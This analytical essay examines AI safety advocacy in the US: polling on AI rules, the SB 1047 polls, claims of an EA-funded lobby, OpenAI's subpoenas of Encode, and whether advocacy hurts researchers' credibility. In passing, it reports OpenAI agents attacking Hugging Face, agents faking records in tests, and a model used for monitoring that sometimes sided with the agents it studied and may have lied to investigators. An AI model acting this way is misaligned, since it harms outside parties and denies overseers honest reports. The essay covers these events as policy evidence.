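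A larger experiment shows how far opinion can be from action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants were randomly assigned an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement.

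The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points, but the balanced and optimistic statements each reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Campaigners should therefore be wary of tests that measure only what people say they will do. The statements were about the economy, so this experiment doesn't show how people respond to warnings of extinction.

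The evidence supports emphasizing concrete harms in petitions and mass advertising. There is much less evidence on private briefings, where a lawmaker has half an hour to ask questions. ControlAI may be right to discuss extinction with members of Parliament even if the same words would make a poor advertisement. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to broader rules on AI, but nobody has yet shown that people who sign a petition about chatbots will later support audits of frontier models.

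### Broad support and low priority

In polls, large majorities support AI safety rules. Gallup surveyed American adults from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

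A person worried about stolen medical records and one worried about extinction could both choose the rules in Gallup's question, and Gallup didn't ask which rules they wanted. The word "maintain" also implied that suitable rules already existed. The result shows that few Americans want fast development regardless of the risks, but it doesn't show support for a particular bill.

Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) similarly combines different risks in one question. In a poll of 2,000 adults that October, 63% said AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or to blackmail users. Someone who expected only blackmail could have said yes.

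The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Many found the argument that regulation might harm innovation convincing, but majorities in both parties still favored all five domestic AI proposals in the survey. This is stronger evidence that support survives an opposing argument than Gallup's question provides, although an advertising campaign would repeat that argument many times.

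Few voters treated AI as a priority until 2026, when Navigator's measure of how much voters care about it rose from 7% to 21%. David Shor, a Democratic pollster quoted by thezvi, said that after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, the issue's importance grew as much in one week as it had in the previous year. AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many people evidently believe the warning but care more about other issues.

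### Two polls on SB 1047

Wording matters most when voters know little about a bill. In summer 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that found more voters against SB 1047 than for it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question. A month later the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

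| | Chamber of Commerce poll | Joint poll |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9–12 August 2024 | 13–14 September 2024 |
| Sample | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| Description of the bill | A new agency would decide how companies develop AI, and "small startup companies" could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines | "Developers of large AI models" would need safety protocols and audits, and a state board would regulate the models |
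| Argument for | None | AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Argument against | Companies could leave and take jobs with them | The bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power |
| Support | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 25% |

The month between the polls doesn't explain the gap, because the institute had found 65% support in early August, around the time of the Chamber's poll. The Chamber had just told participants that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs.

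Senator Scott Wiener said the Chamber's poll question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He was right about the startups, which the bill's cost threshold excluded, but his objection was weaker on the agency, which he didn't remove from the bill until three days after the poll ended.

The joint poll is the fairer of the two, but it isn't conclusive. Support fell to 54% when the pollsters presented more of each side's arguments, and to 48% when they named prominent supporters and opponents. The institute also has a stake in the results, since it says it wants to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Voters were probably reacting to the descriptions they were given more than reporting settled views, which helps explain why both sides kept commissioning polls.

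### Holding both parties

Advocates try to find a Democrat and a Republican to introduce each bill in Congress together, the way Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Members of each party can then ask a colleague they trust about the bill. State lawmakers took the same approach with their letter against the moratorium.

Conservative organizations can make the case for AI legislation in terms that a Democratic-leaning group can't easily use. These organizations include the Alliance for a Better Future, which supports AI safeguards, and two of ARI's allies, the Institute for Family Studies and American Compass. Unions and parents' groups have members in many districts, which most AI safety groups lack. But a union endorsement may make a bill harder for a Republican to support, and a campaign about family values may put off some progressives.

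Public First's separate super PACs let it attack Trump's donors in Manhattan and praise a Republican's loyalty to Trump in Utah. Each message suited its district, but together they make it easy to accuse the network of opportunism.

In Republican states, opponents present the safety groups as outsiders from the left. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode's founder had interned for Cori Bush, a progressive Democrat, and that Encode had deleted a blog post criticizing the immigration enforcement agency. These details have little bearing on the merits of Encode's bills, but they show why a group that wants Republican votes may have to stay quiet on other issues. Encode says it is nonpartisan and has promoted both Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican.

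Republican support also looks weaker for a specific bill than for safety rules in general. In Gallup's poll, 79% of Republicans preferred keeping safety rules. In AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 44% of California Republicans supported Wiener's bill and 33% opposed it. The two polls used different samples and questions, but Republicans may support safety rules less when a Democrat wrote the bill and it would impose costs on businesses.

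### Distrust over present harms

Groups that work on discrimination and privacy object that talk of extinction takes attention from people whom AI already harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH. Participants remained highly concerned about AI's current problems even after reading dramatic warnings about its future.

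That is good evidence about the public, but civil-rights groups also compete with AI safety groups for legislators' time and for space in the text of a law. They have more reason for distrust in that competition, since they fared worse in both the EU's code of practice and its 2026 omnibus.

These groups have worked together most easily against preemption, because they wanted to protect different state laws from the same federal bill. The organizations that Demand Progress gathered didn't have to agree on which AI risk mattered most. Writing a law together is harder, because they have to decide which risks it covers and what to give up when a governor or a committee chair asks for cuts.

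## The charge of a billionaire-funded safety lobby

Critics say that a handful of billionaires pay for what looks like a broad movement for AI safety. The strongest form of the charge is that donors linked to effective altruism (EA) fund the researchers who warn about AI, the nonprofits that write the bills, and the fellows who advise members of Congress on them. Some of the same donors invested in Anthropic, which could gain from rules that its competitors find harder to follow. On this view, legislators mistake the members of one small circle for many independent experts.

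The charge combines four claims: that a few donors supply most of the money, that the groups coordinate, that they hide their donors, and that they want to help Anthropic. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

### From congressional fellows to a memo on "doom"

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro (2023). The foundation gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies that mattered to their funder. Horizon replied that the program did not pursue "particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants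 for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a program doesn't need to screen for views if its applicants already share the funder's concerns. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation and once sat on Horizon's advisory board, told an EA audience in 2017 that even "fairly junior positions" in government can "wield incredible influence". Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes the speech and a RAND spokesperson's reply that Matheny values a wide range of views. But scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows for decades, and members of Congress are free to ignore a fellow's advice.

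David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later gave the charge a name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In September 2026, after several AI executives called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A memo then began circulating in the White House. Its author wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called Anthropic's ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the author was a Trump political adviser who didn't work for the White House, so calling it a White House memo is misleading.

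Much of the memo concerned abortion, veganism and shrimp welfare, which are unrelated to who pays for AI bills. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, thinks that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took the Defense Department's post for satire.

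In October The Stanford Review, a student publication, gave the most detailed version of the charge. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by people linked to effective altruism to use an Anthropic researcher's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face to win support for a slowdown.

### Where the money comes from

Matsakis reported that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. That total covers far more than advocacy. The other large EA-linked donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants. Much of its money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

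Private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, but charities don't have to publish the names of individual donors. Funding is therefore easiest to trace for groups that depend on foundations.

| Group | Known sources of money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | Matsakis |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance | Matsakis |
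| Encode | Philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar; Survival and Flourishing Fund; Future of Life Institute | Washington Examiner, The Stanford Review |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Co-founder Eric Gastfriend at first; the group says individuals fund it | Matsakis, ARI |
| AI Policy Institute | Anonymous donors from technology and finance at first | Matsakis |
| Secure AI Project | None published | Washington Examiner |

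The claim that a few donors supply most of the money is probably right for research groups and think tanks, but it is harder to check for the groups that campaign for bills. Encode has billionaire backers, but its founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from Omidyar's philanthropies, which are better known for supporting liberal causes than for supporting effective altruism. Outsiders cannot work out what share of the field's total advocacy budget any one donor provides.

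The Center for AI Policy is evidence for both sides. It closed when the movement's usual donors stopped funding it, so a few people evidently had the power to end it. But those donors let a Washington lobby with a staff of ten close, which suggests that building one was not their main goal.

In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI has. That is a fair reply to people who think the movement is only about AI, but it doesn't address who funds the AI safety groups.

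### Shared funding and shared direction

The groups do coordinate. Encode and the Secure AI Project lobbied together in three Republican-led states, and in July 2026 Encode helped organize a letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for slower automated AI development. Coalitions of unions and trade associations coordinate in similar ways.

The charge would be more serious if a donor chose the bills a group supported or made it change its position. Neither The Stanford Review nor the parts of the memo that Curi and Caputo quote give an example of this. The groups also want different things. Open Philanthropy funded both the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm wants to preserve American leadership in AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which asked American companies to pause.

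Donors can still shape a field without giving orders. The director of a group that depends on two foundations knows what they care about and may drop an idea they would dislike before anyone objects. This kind of influence leaves no record, so neither critics nor the groups can show whether it happened.

The Stanford Review relies heavily on past jobs, online forum accounts, friendships and marriages. These show that many people in AI safety know one another, which is normal in a small field. Its best evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old. Within 15 minutes, three people had reposted the announcement, including Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Coxon had clearly prepared his announcement, and other people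 may have known it was coming. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and none of this shows that a donor was involved.

Several of the article's other claims are wrong or doubtful. It presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's draft predates OpenAI's disclosure. It names Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Anthony Aguirre. It calls Anthropic the main funder of the election group Public First, though Anthropic's share of the funding was at most 40% after its July gift. It ends by questioning the EA network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they might be.

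### The unnamed donors behind Public First

Critics have a stronger case about hidden donors. By April 2026, when Transformer criticized the practice, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million, apparently from unnamed donors, to its super PACs. The sum had grown to $23.3 million by the end of September.

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had given $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, which disclosed his name. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard".

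Cohen is right that other political groups also withhold their donors' names. Donor disclosure also serves a different purpose from company disclosure, since it helps voters see who is trying to influence them rather than helping outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous. Still, common practice is a poor defense for a group that asks AI companies to disclose more than they are used to disclosing. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy. An OpenAI engineer, for instance, might not want to be seen opposing candidates the company's president is spending money to elect. But Public First Action hasn't offered that explanation.

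The Secure AI Project's founder and policy director both used to work at Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't show that the foundation is among the group's unnamed donors.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to use the courts to find out who was behind some of its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become a for-profit business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas.

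Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests OpenAI made to Encode, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, his allies or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further, seeking the name of every Encode donor with dates and amounts, and all documents about OpenAI's own governance. While SB 53 was still before the Legislature, OpenAI also asked for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

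Kwon said Encode had joined Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called subpoenas routine, said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while legislators were debating the bill.

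OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and the institute has since supported Encode, so an indirect link was conceivable. But that possible link doesn't explain why OpenAI needed documents about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk. Even negotiating a narrower request, as lawyers may expect to do, was a burden for Encode, which had three full-time employees at the time.

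Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand even though, he said, his group had no part in the lawsuit. He said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Kwon responded that the group had campaigned for Musk's position. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned the company against becoming "a frightening power", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

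OpenAI got little from the subpoenas. Encode objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon confirmed that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. In late August, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI for the time being from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025). OpenAI later won the trial against Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026), but that outcome has no bearing on who funds Encode. No public evidence shows that Musk was behind SB 53.

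### The same tests for the industry

The industry's election network, Leading the Future, depends on even fewer donors, since four people supplied nearly all the money in its main committee. That committee also funds its own Democratic and Republican affiliates, which is much clearer evidence of shared direction than two nonprofits hiring the same law firm. Public First has a similar structure.

Leading the Future disclosed more about its donors than Public First did, because its super PACs named their donors. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, and according to Transformer it almost certainly has some besides Leading the Future. But unlike Public First Action, Build American AI was not passing money to super PACs as of April. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports the Trump administration's AI policies, also keeps its donors private and was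 expected to set up a super PAC.

A donor's name doesn't always reveal whose interests are involved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. As a government contractor, the AI company Perplexity can't legally spend on elections, but a separate entity called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

Billionaires therefore fund both sides. Leading the Future's main donors have large stakes in AI companies, so they have a financial interest in the rules. The next question is whether the safety groups' donors have one too.

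### Would the rules favor Anthropic?

Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to regulate in their interest instead of the public's. They can do this by winning weak rules, or strict ones that hurt competitors more. A $5 million audit, for example, would hardly matter to a company with $10 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $20 million.

The people who fund AI safety overlap with the people who built Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, once shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, and works there. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor later convicted of fraud, was another early investor, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Both Amodeis say they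 don't belong to the EA movement, but that doesn't address the financial ties. Open Philanthropy also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so Anthropic isn't the only company with such ties.

The bills don't follow the usual pattern of a large company shutting out small ones. The state frontier safety laws put most of their duties on big developers, including Anthropic, and the FRONTIER Act would require outside audits only of the very largest. That threshold would benefit startups, while Anthropic would have to pay for audits.

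A better version of the argument is that Anthropic already did most of what these laws require. It had a safety framework before SB 53 made one compulsory, so it had less to change than companies with weaker plans. Anthropic also pushed for a milder SB 1047, and its own draft of a federal bill would let only a judge halt a model. Like most companies, it has tried to get rules it can accept. But Encode and ARI often want stricter rules than Anthropic does, which is hard to explain if they are working on its behalf.

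Anthropic and ARI both support chip export controls, which offer Anthropic a clearer commercial benefit because they hold back Chinese competitors. But OpenAI and Google would benefit too, and the bills' sponsors in Congress had their own security reasons.

In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, the commentator Alberto argues that Anthropic used its Mythos model to lobby for government oversight. In 2026 the company announced that the model was unusually good at hacking, withheld it from the public and gave the government access. By May the Trump administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, though it later made the plan voluntary. If Anthropic expected leniency in return, it did not get it in June, when the Commerce Department took action against its Fable 5 model.

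The capture theory is weakest for the groups with the strictest demands. ControlAI's proposed ban, PauseAI's proposed halt and the Sanders–Casar bill would each stop Anthropic from building the models its future revenue depends on.

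## Advocacy and the credibility of AI safety research

Legislators ask AI researchers for advice partly because researchers seem to have less to gain from a law than companies do. A researcher who campaigns for a bill may no longer seem impartial. But if researchers keep quiet, lobbyists will explain the technology to legislators, few of whom can check what they hear.

Advocacy could bias the research. Someone who wants a law passed may choose tests that make models look dangerous, or leave out reassuring results. Others may distrust the work even if it is sound. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes between losing credibility with the public and losing it with other scientists, who judge whether a colleague's work is still objective. Researchers can also lose access, because an AI company can stop inviting an evaluator who embarrasses it and a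 political party can stop listening to a scientist who supports its rival.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

On 19 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks might profit from the bill. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose Action Fund had helped draft the bill. He also held shares in Gray Swan, an AI safety tools company he had co-founded, which launched three days before the report. The bill would have required audits of the largest models, and Gray Swan's tools might have supplied data for those audits. If that increased demand for the tools, his shares would have become more valuable.

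Gray Swan (2024) responded six days later that it had no position on SB 1047 and would never become an auditing company. It said Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million, though shares in such a new private company are hard to price.

Gray Swan's denial answered only part of the charge. SB 1047 also required developers to test their models and add safeguards, so a company that sold AI security products could have found customers without doing any audits, though not many, since the bill covered only the largest models. Giving up the shares removed any future profit, but Hendrycks had owned them while his organization promoted the bill. His position would have been stronger if he had given them up before a critic wrote about them. Fortune (2024) was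 still recounting the episode that November.

Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety while he campaigned for the bill, as Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) pointed out. He told Time that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. Those terms address the financial conflict, but he still had a working relationship with a company the bill could have regulated.

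The Gray Swan dispute was about a bill and a company, not errors in CAIS's research. It shows how advocacy can make people suspicious of a researcher, but it doesn't show that advocacy biased his findings. CAIS also didn't enter politics entirely on its own initiative. A lawyer at the Action Fund told Pirate Wires that CAIS set up the fund partly because Senator Scott Wiener had contacted it.

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* linked CAIS to Irreplaceable, a campaign launched in August 2026 to pause AI and put it under public control. Irreplaceable planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges and offered organizers $2,000 a week. Protos reported that one of the campaign's strategists also works for CAIS, and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship wrote that the campaign had originated at CAIS. Protos is hostile to effective altruism, and a third party's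 remark is weak evidence of who started a campaign. If the remark is accurate, though, members of Congress could fairly ask how a pause fits with the Action Fund's stated goal of keeping American leadership in AI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted governments to be able to slow the automation of AI research if that ever became necessary. The Stanford Review overstates this request when it describes the letter as a call to slow down.

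Fortune (2026) reported that the letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names a day after the letter's publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies.

Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter organizational support. The Stanford Review treats this as a sign that the effective altruism movement was behind it. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had worked for a grantmaker with ties to the movement. The other, Steven Adler, had given money to Jobs and Democracy, one of Public First's super PACs. These links may explain who collected the signatures, but not why so many people signed. OpenAI in particular, which had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier, had no obvious reason to help it.

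Employees of AI companies can be persuasive because they know systems that outsiders can't inspect and appear to be arguing against their employers' commercial interests. But when the chief executive signs the same statement, an employee risks little by signing and may even feel some pressure to do so. A rule that slowed every company would also harm the leading companies less than slowing down alone would.

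In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an earlier letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", according to The Hill. Six of them stayed anonymous. The 2026 letter had almost a hundred times as many names, but it was easier to sign, so each name is weaker evidence of independent judgment. Employees still seem to have limited freedom to use their own words. When the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews about extinction risk in 2026, most of the interviewees had already left their companies. thezvi attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

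### METR's report as political evidence

In August 2026, two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research published an account of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the episode "among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI". METR's president, Chris Painter, later testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, where Senator Josh Hawley displayed a slide about the attack. Two of the other four witnesses, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, also work on AI safety.

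The Stanford Review criticized the report by pointing to its authors' past jobs. Hjalmar Wijk had worked at research groups with ties to effective altruism. Ajeya Cotra had worked for Coefficient Giving, and Ryan Greenblatt for a careers organization it supports. The article identifies no error in the report. More than a month earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents carried out the attack, so that fact doesn't depend on METR.

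*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes disclosures that raise a question about its independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how the main model involved had been trained and used. In a footnote, the investigators say that METR needs good relationships with AI companies and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the investigators stand by their conclusions.

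If the authors' ties to the safety movement biased the report, they would probably have made it more alarming, while dependence on OpenAI would have made it milder. These pressures may not cancel out, but the text offers some reassurance. It includes two findings that a team trying to frighten Congress could have left out: agents had faked parts of their records only in small tests, and nobody found a case in which they erased their logs afterwards.

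A less obvious weakness is that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, because they couldn't read them all. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that it sometimes sided with the agents it was studying and that they can't rule out that it lied to them. This matters more for the report's claims about the agents' motives than for its count of the agents involved, which is easier to check.

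METR also makes policy requests. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs led to the behavior. Such investigations would fill the largest gap in METR's own report. They would also create more work for organizations like METR, though an organization that doesn't charge for them has little money to gain.

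Cotra went further in a personal essay published the same week as the report on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last, and wrote that she wasn't speaking for METR or her fellow investigators. Publishing the essay separately kept her opinions out of the report, but opponents can easily quote it against the report.

### Experiments on scientists who take sides

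Most of the experiments on whether advocacy affects researchers' credibility concern climate scientists. In summer 2014, according to a co-author's account in The Conversation, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked 1,235 American adults to read a biography and one Facebook post by Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist. The post contained one of six statements, ranging from information to support for particular policies. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

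Kotcher and colleagues published this result in 2017 and concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. But if they divided the participants evenly, only about 200 people read each statement, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust. The climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to take the result as "a green light" in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

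Taking sides in an election looks much riskier. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and half read about its new page design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect. It also lowered the share who asked for a *Nature* article about vaccines from 37% to 23%, and slightly reduced their trust in US scientists. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

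Two newer studies of protest seem to disagree. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. A scientist's credibility did not suffer when he joined the protest, but his involvement didn't increase opposition to drilling either. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, did find a cost, in two experiments:

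| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 491 | 636 |
| Activist scientist | Attends rallies and writes to politicians | Arrested for blocking a railway |
| Comparison scientist | Gives public lectures and talks to the media | Teaches and does research |
| Competence or expertise, out of 7 | 5.44 for the activist, 5.65 for the other | 5.42 for the activist, 6.24 for the other |
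| Effect on the message or findings | No clear effect on agreement | Credibility of 6.7 out of 10, against 8.2 |

The studies may disagree because they made different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who protested with one who only endorsed the protest, so both had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared activists with scientists who had not taken a side. They also describe an earlier experiment in which opinion articles raised climate scientists' credibility, but not if the articles recommended regulation, as most AI safety groups do.

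None of these experiments tested AI researchers or legislators. The participants read a few lines about a stranger, while a congressional aide may meet the same researcher several times and ask what other groups think. Aides also deal with interested parties every day, so taking a policy position may hurt a researcher's credibility less with them than with the public. But a legislator who dislikes a bill has a reason to publicize a conflict of interest even if it doesn't bother her.

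Of these results, Zhang's should worry AI researchers the most, because some researchers now help fund election campaigns. One METR employee, for example, gave to ARI PAC. A private gift is much less visible than an endorsement by *Nature*, and ARI PAC's support for both parties should reduce the harm. But if METR itself backed candidates, it could lose the trust of the opposing party, and it needs both parties to believe its reports.

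### How well the safeguards work

Research groups have tried several ways to protect their credibility:

| Safeguard | Example | Benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal entities | CAIS and its Action Fund | Keeps research and lobbying budgets apart | The same people may represent both |
| Published conflicts | METR's footnotes about OpenAI | Readers can allow for possible bias | The conflict still exists |
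| Refusing company money | METR's unpaid investigation | Removes a direct financial motive | The company still controls access |
| Expert panels | California's 2025 report on frontier AI | Offers advice that isn't tied to a bill | Panels are slow, and members have their own views |

The California panel was the most successful of these with legislators. Fei-Fei Li, who opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders, and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent supporter of the bill, reviewed the draft. Bommasani and colleagues took no side on any bill, so supporters of SB 53 could cite them as neutral experts. But the work took nine months, and one of the leaders later joined Anthropic. Climate science has a permanent version of this arrangement, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tries to inform policy without recommending any.

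Separate legal entities add the least credibility, because they exist mainly to satisfy tax law. Few people who distrust Hendrycks as a lobbyist will trust him more when he speaks for the charity. For METR, a legal right to investigate serious incidents would help more than refusing a fee, because OpenAI could no longer decide what investigators see.

### Whether researchers can be neutral

Some scientists argue that neutrality is itself a political choice. If researchers believe a technology could kill many people and say nothing about the laws that might prevent it, their silence helps whoever benefits from having no law. Massey University makes a related point about climate policy, where interest groups without scientific support have taken the place of absent scientists. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* suggests that scientists who judge a threat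 to be extreme may risk as much credibility by staying out of advocacy as by taking part.

Researchers can warn about a danger without campaigning for a particular law. The research group METR can report that hundreds of AI agents joined an attack and leave Congress to choose among audits, liability and a ban. Its choice to study rogue agents rather than, say, biased hiring software does reflect a judgment about what matters. But a senator who opposes every AI bill can still use its findings, and may be more willing to believe them if METR hasn't campaigned against her.

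That reply is convincing for organizations whose main value is that both sides trust their facts, but less so for an individual scientist who has no such role, or when a bill depends on technical details that legislators are likely to get wrong. Even then, a researcher could explain a bill without campaigning for it, for example by pointing out the gap in SB 53's rules on loss of control.

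## Whether advocacy changed outcomes

Encode says it helped pass safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Estimating that impact is especially hard for AI safety laws. Only three states have passed one for frontier models, which is too few for statistical analysis, and unions, companies, researchers and governors were all trying to influence those laws at the same time. Advocacy groups also report their own successes, often while raising money. If a group persuades an aide to drop a bad clause before anyone publishes it, outsiders never learn that the clause existed.

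### From meetings to laws

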